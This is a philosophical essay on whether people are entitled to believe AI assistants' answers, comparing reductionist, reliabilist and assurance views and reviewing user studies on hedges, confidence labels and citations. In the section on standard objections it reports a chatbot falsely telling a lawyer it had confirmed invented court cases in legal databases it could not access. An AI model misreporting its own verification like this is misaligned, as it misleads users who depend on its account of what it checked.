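# Reliance and trust in AI testimony: reductionist, reliabilist and assurance views

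## What it means to rely on a source and to trust a speaker

The epistemology of testimony studies the beliefs people form from what others tell them. Much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes this way, as does everyone's knowledge of their own birthday. Philosophers ask when a person may believe what she is told, and what her belief is then based on. David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposing answers in the eighteenth century, and the modern debate still largely follows their disagreement. Nearly all of this work assumed a human speaker, and philosophers are now asking how much of it applies to the answers AI systems produce.

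Suppose a user wants to know whether she can take two common medicines together. In one case she asks a pharmacist, who says that she can, at the ordinary doses. In the other she asks an AI assistant and gets the same answer in nearly the same words. The answer is true, and she believes it in both cases, though she has no medical training and doesn't check it elsewhere. What entitles her to believe it in each case?

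The correctness of an answer is not enough to entitle the user to believe it, since a coin toss also comes out right half the time. The entitlement must come from something else, and the two answers were produced in very different ways. The pharmacist drew on years of training and perhaps a glance at a database, and the user can find the pharmacist at the same counter tomorrow.

The assistant's answer comes from a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, which may include both package leaflets and idle forum posts. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the text's actual continuation more probable. The developers then adjust the model further, using sample answers, ratings of its output and tasks whose results a program can check,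 so that it gives more helpful and, they hope, more accurate replies. When the user sends her question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Many assistants also write out intermediate steps before the answer, or run a web search and use the results. The same procedure produces true and false answers, and the false ones can be just as fluent. Ordinarily nobody at the company reads the answer before the user does. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Duncan Pritchard (2026) describes such a system as an effective mimic of human reasoning that does not understand its own output, though he acknowledges that some researchers disagree.

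### Betrayal and disappointment

In everyday English the user may "trust" the pharmacist, the assistant and her bathroom scales. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, and most later philosophers have worked from that distinction. In her example, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on any good will towards them. People who trust someone, however, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

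Two cases from an article about ChatGPT in The Conversation illustrate the test. Someone goes on vacation and trusts Roxy to water her prizewinning tulips. If Roxy carelessly lets them die, the owner might rightly feel betrayed. If the owner had instead left the job to an automatic sprinkler, and the tulips had died because it failed to come on, she might well be disappointed, but it would be a mistake for her to feel betrayed.

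We can rely on people without trusting them, so the distinction between reliance and trust is not simply one between things and people. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. They may have no choice but to keep buying food there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, long after they have stopped trusting anyone. Pritchard describes a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client can sensibly rely on this adviser without trusting him. Our user could likewise rely on her pharmacist without trusting him, counting only on his fear of losing his licence.

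Philosophers dispute what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Baier's answer was good will. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's counterexample of a patient who trusts a doctor simply for the doctor's professionalism and expects no good will. Katherine Hawley, whose account appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, replaces good will with commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on him, but I have no complaint on the day he brings less. If we have been planning tomorrow's lunch together, he may have taken on a commitment, and I may fairly expect an apology if he brings less. Hawley's account seems to fit the pharmacist better than Baier's does, because the user can trust him even if he finds her tiresome, provided he considers it his job to answer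 such questions properly.

The word "betrayal" also raises a difficulty. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* complains that philosophers have dropped the half of Baier's sentence about being let down. On its account, betrayal requires a relationship that depends on loyalty, so a stranger who gives me the wrong time or a climbing partner who drops my rope has let me down but has not betrayed me. That seems right about the pharmacist too. If he guessed, "betrayed" may be too strong a word for what the user could feel on finding out, but she would have a grievance against him even if the guess was correct. The test therefore works best in Baier's own, weaker form, in which trust is the kind of dependence where somebody can let you down, and betrayal is the gravest way of doing it.

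### Whether trust can extend to machines

Baier's account rules out trusting the sprinkler, and Karen Jones made the exclusion explicit in 1996. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she writes: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." Her reason is that trusting involves counting on good will, which only things with wills can have. People often cite the first half of her sentence without the second. She uses "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, so the user could trust the company behind the assistant. The words "or artificial" also allow for trusting the assistant itself if it is an artificial agent rather than a piece of machinery, but her remark doesn't settle which it is.

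Nguyen thinks the exclusion was a mistake. He takes seriously the way climbers talk of trusting a rope and earthquake survivors talk of the ground betraying them. To trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Trusting a source of information in some domain therefore means having an attitude of not questioning what it delivers there. This attitude combines a disposition to accept the information immediately with a further disposition to turn aside questions about doing so. A novice climber already relies on the rope for her life, but she doesn't yet trust it, because she keeps testing it and reassuring herself. An experienced climber does trust it, since she relies on it without thinking about whether it will hold.

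A rope owes nobody anything, yet its failure can feel like betrayal. Nguyen explains that when we stop questioning a thing, we build it into our own thinking and acting, so its failure feels something close to the failure of our own memory or hands. He finds in Sanford Goldberg's work the reply that anger at a phone is really anger at its makers. He answers that this can't be the whole explanation, because nobody designed the ground and the builders of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work. A climber with an old rope also wants to know what that rope has been through, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's intentions.

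Nguyen and Jones disagree about how to use the word "trust", but they may disagree less about the attitudes it describes. Nguyen says he is describing a second form of trust alongside trust in agents, and that he doesn't mean to make objects targets of moral criticism. Others also use the word broadly. Pritchard speaks of "object trust" in parachutes and weather apps, but keeps Baier's point that such things only disappoint us. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will come through, from affective trust, in which one expects the other to come through because they ought to. *Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) describes a basic stance, prior to any justified belief, that people take towards objects and their own senses as well as each other.

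In Nguyen's sense, the user may well trust the assistant, and she does if she stopped double-checking its answers months ago. But this describes her frame of mind, and Nguyen warns against confusing what it is to trust with the grounds on which someone came to trust. A climber may stop questioning a rope because it has held a hundred times, while a toddler eats whatever a parent hands over without having any reasons. Both have the same unquestioning attitude, so that attitude alone can't establish what the user is entitled to believe. Baier's narrower sense of trust raises a more directly relevant question, which is whether there is anyone behind the assistant's answer who could let the user down.

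### Testimony, warrant and defeaters

Testimony, in the philosophical sense, is telling someone that something is so, in speech or in writing. Whether the assistant's output qualifies depends on how strictly we define "telling". Nick Leonard's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews C. A. J. Coady's influential and demanding definition. Under that definition, the statement must be evidence and the speaker must offer it as evidence; the speaker must have the relevant competence or authority; and the statement must bear on an unresolved question and be directed to people who need evidence about it. The pharmacist easily meets these conditions. For the assistant, the first difficulty is whether it can offer a statement as evidence.

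Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In one, a speaker reasonably intends to convey information through an act of communication. In the other, a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. The second sense comes much closer to describing AI output, but it still requires an act of communication, and a sceptic will say that a machine performs none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* allows that a testifier could at least in principle be a reliable robot without free will. People can also form good beliefs from a source that does not testify, as they do when they read a thermometer.

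Warrant is whatever makes a belief epistemically well supported, and so a candidate for knowledge if it is true. The coin-tosser's belief lacks warrant. Some philosophers say "justification" instead, and a few, including Tyler Burge, distinguish the two, but the difference matters little here.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the warrant a belief had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish two kinds. If the user comes to doubt that the assistant is reliable about medicines, she has a psychological defeater. If she has no such doubt but ought to, say because she has seen it get several similar questions wrong and ignored the errors, she has a normative defeater, which removes or weakens her warrant even if she remains confident.

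### What the three theories hold

Reductionists, following Hume, hold that a hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the source reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. For example, the user might have noticed over the years that pharmacists' advice works out well. Her warrant then reduces to perception, memory and inference, hence the view's name. Non-reductionists, following Reid, reject this requirement and hold that hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them unless there is a defeater.

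Reliabilists hold that a belief based on testimony has warrant if the processes that produced it tend to yield truths, whether or not the hearer could show that they do. They disagree about whether the relevant processes are the speaker's, the hearer's, or both.

Assurance theorists hold that a speaker who tells someone that something is so takes responsibility to the listener for its truth, and that this assurance is part of what warrants the listener's belief. They deny that the assurance works as evidence, because a speaker can only give it intentionally, whereas a fingerprint is evidence whatever anyone intended. Some of them, including Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran in their later work, also require the speaker to be reliable.

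Reductionism and reliabilism are easy to confuse because both are concerned with reliable sources. Reliabilists say that a reliable source can be enough for warrant, while reductionists say that the hearer must also have reasons to think the source reliable. Suppose a user opens the first chatbot she comes across and knows nothing about it, but it happens to be excellent on medicines. A reliabilist can credit her with warrant straight away, but a reductionist can't do so until the user has some reason to think the chatbot reliable.

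The two views can also disagree when the hearer has good reasons to believe the speaker but the speaker's answer is unreliable. Suppose the user has seen over twenty years that her pharmacist gives good advice. Today, out of character, he makes up an answer about whether her medicines are safe together, and it happens to be correct. She has the reasons a reductionist requires. A reliabilist who thinks it matters how the speaker produced the answer will say that her belief lacks something, and Goldberg uses a pair of cases with this pattern to argue that it does matter. The reductionist can agree that luck prevents her from knowing the medicines are safe together and still insist that she was justified in believing it.

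Reliabilism, a view about what a hearer's warrant consists in, is also distinct from non-reductionism, a view about what she must have before she believes a speaker. Peter Graham and Ernest Sosa have defended both, but Benjamin McMyler accepts the non-reductionist default right to believe and explains the warrant by assurance.

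## Reductionism: warrant from the user's own evidence

According to reductionists, a user who asks her assistant about the two medicines has only seen words appear on a screen. To be justified in believing the answer, she needs an independent reason to think that statements from this source on this kind of subject are usually true.

### The Positive Reasons thesis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement Positive Reasons and describes it as necessary and sufficient for justified belief, provided the hearer has no unanswered defeater. The reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. If the user believes the pharmacist because her doctor recommended him, something other than testimony has to support her confidence in the doctor.

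Her belief is the conclusion of a short inference. The source said that the medicines are safe together, and the source is usually right about such things, so the medicines are probably safe together. She gets the first premise by reading the screen. The second must come from memory and induction, and reductionists disagree over what it should be about.

Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which they apply to whatever they hear. Local reductionists want evidence about this speaker, on this subject and in these circumstances. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading local reductionist, objected that testimony is too varied for the global version to work. Our friends are nearly always right about what music they like but much less reliable about politics, so a single figure for both would be misleading. P. D. Magnus makes a similar point about AI in *On trusting chatbots*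 (2025). We could not infer Gemini's truth rate from ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT's own rate changes with the topic and the wording of the question. The local version is therefore the one to consider when deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

Hume required evidence for trusting testimony because, on his general view of experience, we perceive no necessary connection between a report and the fact it reports. We have only found that witnesses are usually right, and that they are right less often in some conditions than in others. Believing a witness is therefore like any other inference from past experience, and the belief should be as strong as that experience warrants.

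Fricker's main worry is gullibility. If hearers needed no positive reasons, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, so long as nothing made her doubt him. In Lackey's version, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence against the report, but she knows nothing about how aliens come to write things down, so believing it seems irrational.

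Reid defended the default right to believe testimony by appealing to human nature. People have a disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe what they hear, and some sense of when not to. Even if this argument works for human speakers, language models have no natural disposition to tell the truth. A non-reductionist who wants to extend the default right to AI needs another basis for it.

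### How far a reliable source should move a belief

Suppose the user somehow knows that an assistant answers 90% of yes/no questions about medicines correctly, and that it is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. How confident should she be after a "yes"? That depends on how likely she thought "yes" was beforehand, which is her prior. Bayes' rule gives:

probability of yes = (0.9 × prior) ÷ (0.9 × prior + 0.1 × (1 − prior))

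If she had no idea either way, her prior is 0.5, and the result is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If she had good grounds for expecting "no" and gave "yes" only a 10% chance, the same answer from the same source raises that chance only to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

If ten out of 100 such questions have "yes" as the true answer, the assistant gets nine of those ten right and nine of the other 90 wrong, so half of its 18 yeses are mistakes. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, because 81 of its 82 noes are correct. A single yes would raise the user's confidence from a 10% prior to 90% only if the source were right nearly 99% of the time.

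The reductionist's second premise, that the source is usually right, can be true and well supported while the conclusion remains doubtful. The user's warrant also depends on how surprising the answer is.

### Building a track record

The user doesn't start out knowing that the assistant is right 90% of the time, but she might find out by asking questions whose answers she can check. Suppose she checks 30 answers and finds no mistakes. If the assistant's error rate were 10%, the probability of this result would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. At an error rate of 9.5% it would be 5%, so 9.5% is the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate. When there are no mistakes, dividing three by the number of checks gives approximately this bound. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error, while a single mistake among the original 30 raises it to about 15%.

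The upper bound is pessimistic. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely would put the chance that the next answer is right at 31/32, or 97%. If the user had given an answer a 10% chance of being true, its probability rises to a little over 75% on that estimate, but only to about 50% on the pessimistic one. Thirty checks therefore give her decent grounds for believing unsurprising answers, but much weaker grounds for believing surprising ones.

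Both calculations assume that the 30 questions are a fair sample of the ones she will ask later. They probably aren't, because she can check the answers she already knows or can easily look up, and she wants the assistant for the others. This matters less with human sources because, as Magnus points out, it would be a coincidence if someone's expertise ended exactly where the listener's own knowledge does.

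He argues that chatbots don't allow the same inference, and gives an example from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. The "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" is a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. When he asked about it at the start of a session, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he asked first about a well-known related topic, the argument from inductive risk, the answer could be pretty good, and the chatbot then went on to produce several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. In one exchange it named the thesis after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A user who checked the first answer against what she knew, and trusted the second on the strength of it, would have gone wrong. (Magnus calls this method "calibration", a word that more often refers to the match between a source's confidence and its accuracy.)

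One failure in an old model doesn't show how often a good record in one subject fails to carry over to another. But the user needs some evidence that it does carry over, and a clean record in geography doesn't provide that evidence for medicine.

Developers and outside testers can test a model on thousands of questions, including hard ones, and compare its answers with an answer key. The user only reads the published scores, so for her they are testimony. Under Positive Reasons, she can use them if she has independent reasons to believe the testers. Perhaps she has bought enough washing machines to know that published product tests tend to match her own experience. That gives her some reason to trust the testers, but testing washing machines is very different from testing a model's answers about drug interactions. The test questions may also differ from hers, and the company may have replaced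 the model since the test.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

If the source's record is limited, the user might still judge the particular answer. Magnus reviews the methods people use to assess claims they find online and argues that these methods work badly for chatbots.

His argument about authority is the least convincing for a reductionist. He holds that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of discourse and none of the world, and so produces sentences with no concern for their truth. But a reductionist needs only a dependable connection between the outputs and the facts, and evidence of it, which we can have for a thermometer even though it has no concern for the temperature. Part of his case is also out of date. He objected that quoting a source properly means consulting it, which assistants now do when they search the web and use the results.

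His argument about style is better. People who write fluently in the language of physics usually know some physics, because they tend to learn the two together, so a reader can treat the right vocabulary as a modest sign of knowledge. A language model learns to produce expert-sounding prose whether or not the content is right, so the user's experience of human writers misleads her.

Users can reject an answer that is absurd on its face, as anyone could who noticed that "Popper" isn't "Rudner", but plausibility alone doesn't give them reason to accept one. When little is at stake, a person's sincere assertion of a plausible claim may be reason enough to believe it. Magnus thinks this fails for chatbots because their output doesn't distinguish an assertion from a guess.

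She could also ask a second chatbot, but Magnus says this leaves her little better off. The benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose she thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true, and each chatbot is right 90% of the time. A yes from the first raises the probability to 50%. A yes from the second raises it to 90% if their errors are independent, but adds nothing if they always err together. Models trained on much the same text presumably fall somewhere in between, and Magnus offers no measurement of where.

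He doesn't claim to have proved that nobody could have good reason to believe a chatbot. He says there may be other methods, and that people can combine the ones he discusses.

### Whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones

Experiments test more directly how much users learn from reading an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave each of 301 people 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so that between 50% and 63% of the answers were right.

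Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations reached 59% to 60%, while the figure for the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, was 75% to 78%. The models had information that would have helped people sort the answers, but their explanations mostly failed to convey it. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

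In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues found a similarly small effect in a much larger sample. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day, calculating acceleration by multiplying mass by force, and starting a blood-pressure drug at 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants rated the accuracy of the correct answers at 3.78 on average and the incorrect ones at 3.63, on a five-point scale.

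These participants had to judge by reading, but those in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) could check answers by following links or using a search panel. The 192 participants, none with a medical job, answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. When the answers came with no display of uncertainty, participants agreed with about 83% of the right ones and 52% of the wrong ones. On those figures, a participant's agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.6, compared with nine for a "yes" from the 90% source in the earlier calculation. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and having great confidence in the results got half the questions right.

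Users can't solve the problem by being generally trusting or distrustful. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Participants with greater chatbot literacy, however, gave more accurate final answers when the chatbot was wrong.

The studies by Steyvers and Villavicencio used difficult questions and a high share of wrong answers, which such experiments need in order to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Errors are rarer in daily use, so someone who believed every answer might do quite well. But her warrant would then come from evidence about the source's general record, because looking at the answer itself adds so little.

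### Hedges, confidence labels and citations

Developers can try to supply the missing evidence along with the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of verbal hedges, in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with AI answers that opened with an expression of doubt. First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

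Hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often on the wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues had models write unsure, somewhat sure and sure versions of their explanations, then worked out what would have happened if people had seen only the version that matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates would have been closer to the models' real accuracy, and they would have distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This was a calculation from existing responses, but it suggests that part of the problem is how models word their answers.

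More recent tests are less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues compared a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and red shading on uncertain words. None improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. Guessing would give 50%. Shading made people agree with the answers more often. Scores on each step made them check less, and they searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. The researchers suspect the scores themselves were partly responsible, since models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

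Warren and colleagues labeled answers as high or low confidence regardless of whether they were right. People rated the answers' accuracy at 3.77 on average with a high label and 3.62 with a low one, so the arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did. In interviews, people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, others took it as faithfulness to a source, and one participant assumed the system had already double-checked a very confident answer.

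Citations seem more promising, because the user can check them herself. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, which were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and one citation raised it as much as five.

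Participants checked citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and "checking" only meant hovering over the number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Even the relevant pages came from a search that the researchers ran after the chatbot had written its answer. The citations therefore didn't show where the answer came from, and most people trusted it more without looking at them. For a reductionist, an unopened citation is weak evidence at best. It could support belief if the user had learned that a particular assistant's citations usually back up its claims, but she would first have to open a fair number of them.

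### Testing whether an answer is stable

A user who doesn't know a subject can still learn something about an answer by asking again and seeing whether it changes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, built a "reliance certificate" on this idea. The certificate applies to recommendations between two options where no settled right answer exists, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They use "warrant" to mean the range of situations over which a recommendation has support, which is narrower than the philosophical sense. The certificate has four tiers of tests, and a recommendation fails a tier if it reverses even once.

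| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the answer first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the same question again, ten times | College students, same wording | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, with the decision kept the same | Options in reverse order, or "which is worse?" | No Warrant |
| T2 | A narrower case | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | A broader or neighbouring case | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

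A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant. Across seven models and 100 questions, the number of No Warrant results ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for a small Llama model. The models' stated confidence was unreliable. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence in choices that failed both T0 and T1. Since there was no answer key, Vardi and Sedoc compared the categories with the choices of 63 people. A stronger category was associated with more agreement among the people, and the association was significant for six of the seven models.

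The certificate wasn't designed for factual claims, but some of it applies to them. If the assistant's answer about the two medicines switches between yes and no when the user repeats or rewords her question, at least one answer is wrong and she has a defeater. If the answer reverses for people with kidney disease, she learns that she needs to find out whether she has it. She can run these tests herself, without taking anyone's word. If the assistant passes them, she learns much less, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The comparison with human opinion doesn't solve this problem, since people can agree on something false.

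### The standard objections, applied to AI

Critics of reductionism have mostly argued that it leaves people with too little warrant. C. A. J. Coady argued that the global version is circular. To confirm that Alice's reports are true I may need Bill's word, and to confirm Bill's I may need Carly's, until I either come back to Alice or go on forever. Local reductionists reply that people can often check for themselves, for example by going to see the puppy a friend says he has.

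This objection has less force in the case of AI, because testers can compare many of a model's answers with facts established by other means. But users can still easily reason in a circle by asking a model whether its own answers are true. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access.

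Coady also argued that nobody has personally confirmed enough of history, medicine or biology to know that testimony about them is reliable. Reductionists such as Peter Lipton answer that a hearer can infer the best explanation of what she hears, and Alvin Goldman and others have given Bayesian accounts of how the evidence could build up. Bulk testing of AI gives the testers the evidence they would otherwise lack, but the ordinary user knows their results only through testimony, so her evidence about AI is no better than her evidence about the people who test it.

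Young children are another difficulty for reductionism, because a three-year-old seems justified in believing her parents but can't have gathered evidence that they are reliable. Fricker responded by exempting children who are still developing and holding adults to the full requirement. The objection is much weaker for AI, since few people would insist that a three-year-old is justified in believing a chatbot. But an adult with no medical training is in a similar position to the child when she asks a chatbot about drug interactions, and Fricker's exemption doesn't cover her.

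A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing him, although she knows nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies that she can draw on the context, for example that people on a street often know the area and seldom have a reason to lie about it. This reply is harder to use for AI, because the traveller can't use what she knows about people to judge when a language model is likely to be wrong. A reductionist may accept that a first-time user of an unfamiliar chatbot lacks warrant, which sounds less harsh than saying so of the traveller.

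The psychological objection to reductionism gains the most force when applied to AI. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber argue that people are poor at detecting false testimony, so a theory that requires them to monitor speakers for signs of it will leave them with little warrant. Other researchers dispute the evidence about human speakers. The experiments described above suggest that people are also poor at detecting false answers from AI, and users don't seem to realise this. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of the chatbots' answers.

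A reductionist can reply that positive reasons have sources other than monitoring, and that a user who has spent months checking an assistant's answers in the relevant subject may have many such reasons. The reductionist can also accept that many users have less warrant than they suppose. On either reply, someone who has used an excellent medical assistant for a year without ever checking an answer or looking into its record isn't justified in believing anything it has told her about medicines, however accurate it is.

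## Reliabilism: warrant from the reliability of the source

Reliabilists can disagree about the user who never looked into her medical assistant's record. If the assistant really is excellent, she may be warranted in believing it, because warrant depends on how her beliefs came about and she needn't be able to defend them. Reliabilists say the same about eyesight. Most people couldn't explain how their eyes work or prove that they work well, yet they are surely justified in believing there is a table in front of them.

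The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with a friend who tells you that a concert starts in an hour. She is nearly always right about concerts, and you are good at noticing when she is trying to deceive you. Together these facts make your belief the result of a reliable process, even if you have never thought about either fact.

### Producing a claim and filtering it

The example involves two processes: the friend's production of the claim and your filtering of it. Reliabilists disagree about whether both matter.

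Alvin Goldman's early reliabilism counted only processes in the believer's own mind. How a speaker arrived at a claim was part of the hearer's surroundings. It could affect how often she ended up with the truth, but it wasn't part of how she formed her belief. Sanford Goldberg argues against this with the pair of cases mentioned earlier, in which a trusted speaker either knows what he says or, out of character, makes it up and happens to be right. The hearer listens equally carefully both times but seems to gain knowledge only when the speaker has it, so the difference must lie in what he did. Goldberg concludes that the processes that determine how reliable a hearer's belief is include the cognitive processes that produced the testimony. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, calls this the extendedness hypothesis.

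The word "cognitive" makes it unclear how this applies to AI. If a language model's computation counts as cognitive, Goldberg could extend the user's process to include it. Otherwise the computation remains part of the user's surroundings, and a reliabilist who wants to credit the user with warrant must account for the model's error rate in some other way.

A fault in the hearer can also prevent testimony from giving knowledge. In one of Jennifer Lackey's cases, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin tells Quinn, truthfully, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Kevin knows this, but Lackey denies that Quinn does, since Quinn would have believed it even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking. A user who would accept anything her AI assistant told her is in the same position as Quinn, however reliable the assistant is.

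Most users aren't that bad at filtering answers, but they have few cues to go on. *Deception detection research* quotes Lackey as saying that adults have ample evidence that nervousness, lack of eye contact and confused behaviour are signs of an unreliable speaker. A chatbot's text shows none of these. If users filtered a 95% accurate assistant's answers as the participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment did when they saw no uncertainty display, they would reject a sixth of the right answers. About 97% of the answers they accepted would be right, but nearly all of that reliability would come from the assistant.

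Some reliabilists, including Mikkel Gerken and Duncan Pritchard, also consider the other sources the hearer might have asked. Lackey makes a similar point in an interview with Marshall in *on testimony*. Suppose one reliable speaker is surrounded by many unreliable ones, and by luck you ask the reliable one for directions. You may have a justified true belief that isn't knowledge. The same could be true of a user who happens to pick the one good medical chatbot in an app store full of poor ones.

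### Learning from words

Philosophers have often compared testimony to a bucket brigade, in which people can pass on only the water they have. On this view, a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. If the view is right and language models know nothing, then nobody can learn anything from their testimony.

Lackey thinks this picture is wrong. In her best-known counterexample, a devout creationist called Stella teaches biology to fourth-graders. Stella doesn't believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and so doesn't know it. But she has read the textbooks and thinks she should keep her religion out of the classroom, so she tells her pupils that it's true. They believe her, and Lackey argues that they come to know it even though Stella doesn't.

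The pupils' knowledge could still depend on Stella's careful reading. Lackey's consistent liar is a stranger case because the speaker is wrong about what is in front of her. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake each animal on a certain list for the next one, so when she sees a deer, for example, she believes it is a horse. Surgeons then alter the lesion so that whenever she decides to say something about a horse, she says it about a deer. Because the two errors cancel out, what she says about these animals is reliably true even though her beliefs about them are false, and Lackey holds that a listener can learn from what she says.

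Lackey concludes that "we learn from one another's words", and that what matters is how reliable someone is as a speaker, regardless of how reliable she is as a believer. This view seems especially well suited to language models, because we could measure how often a model's statements are true without first settling whether it believes them.

Both cases are disputed. Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, agrees that Stella's pupils gain knowledge but says they get it from whoever originally knew about evolution, and that Stella merely connects them to that person. An assistant that finds a page by an expert and reports it correctly might connect a user to the expert in the same way. This is harder to claim when the model has combined material from many texts into an answer that no single person gave.

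Faulkner agrees that we could learn from Bertha, but he says we would be treating her "as a thermometer" and drawing an inference from the fact that her statements tend to be true. In central cases of testimony, people tell us what they believe, which Bertha can't do. On his view, then, users can learn from a reliable language model that has no beliefs, but only as they would from any other reliable sign. If the inference has to rest on the user's own evidence, the user again needs to know the model's track record.

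Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, finds the case of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution, convincing, but doubts that what speakers say generally matters more than what they believe. Pupils who found out why Stella rejects evolution might come to reject it too, which suggests that they had been assuming she believed what she taught. People are also more often careful about what they believe and careless or dishonest about what they say than the other way round. Liars and flatterers are far more common than speakers like Stella, so a sensible listener wants to know what the speaker really thinks. This argument is good for people but doesn't carry over to a system that has no beliefs, because there are none for a listener to find out, though this also leaves the user with one fewer thing to check.

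### Why Lackey asks for more

Lackey seems to deny that chatbots testify, even though one of her two senses of testimony doesn't depend on what the speaker intended. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes her as saying that "testimonial beliefs are acquired from persons", who differ from other sources in having all sorts of intentions, desires, goals and motives. Lackey uses "person" broadly enough to cover some animals, but not devices.

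I don't think this restriction follows from the cases of Stella and Bertha, in which the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant to whether the hearer learns. It does show what Lackey takes testimony to be. A user could still gain a warranted belief from a device, but Lackey wouldn't classify that belief as testimonial.

Lackey's other condition, that the hearer have positive reasons for accepting the statement, matters more to the user. She calls her view dualism because it requires both these reasons and a reliable statement from the speaker. She supports the demand for reasons with the alien notebook described earlier. In the version she gives Marshall, the alien's report is true and reliably written, but believing it is still irrational. For all the reader knows, aliens routinely deceive each other, the apparent diary is science fiction, or it is written in "Twenglish", a language just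 like English except that "not" affirms a statement.

Lackey supports the demand for reliability with another case. Fred has excellent reasons to trust Helen, who tells him that Pauline is an expert on birds. Helen is wrong this time, and Pauline is unreliable about birds. Pauline then tells Fred that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird, which happens to be true. Lackey denies that Fred is justified in believing this, because his good reasons have led him to an unreliable source. A user would be in Fred's position if they followed a reputable reviewer's mistaken recommendation of a poor chatbot and got an answer that happened to be right.

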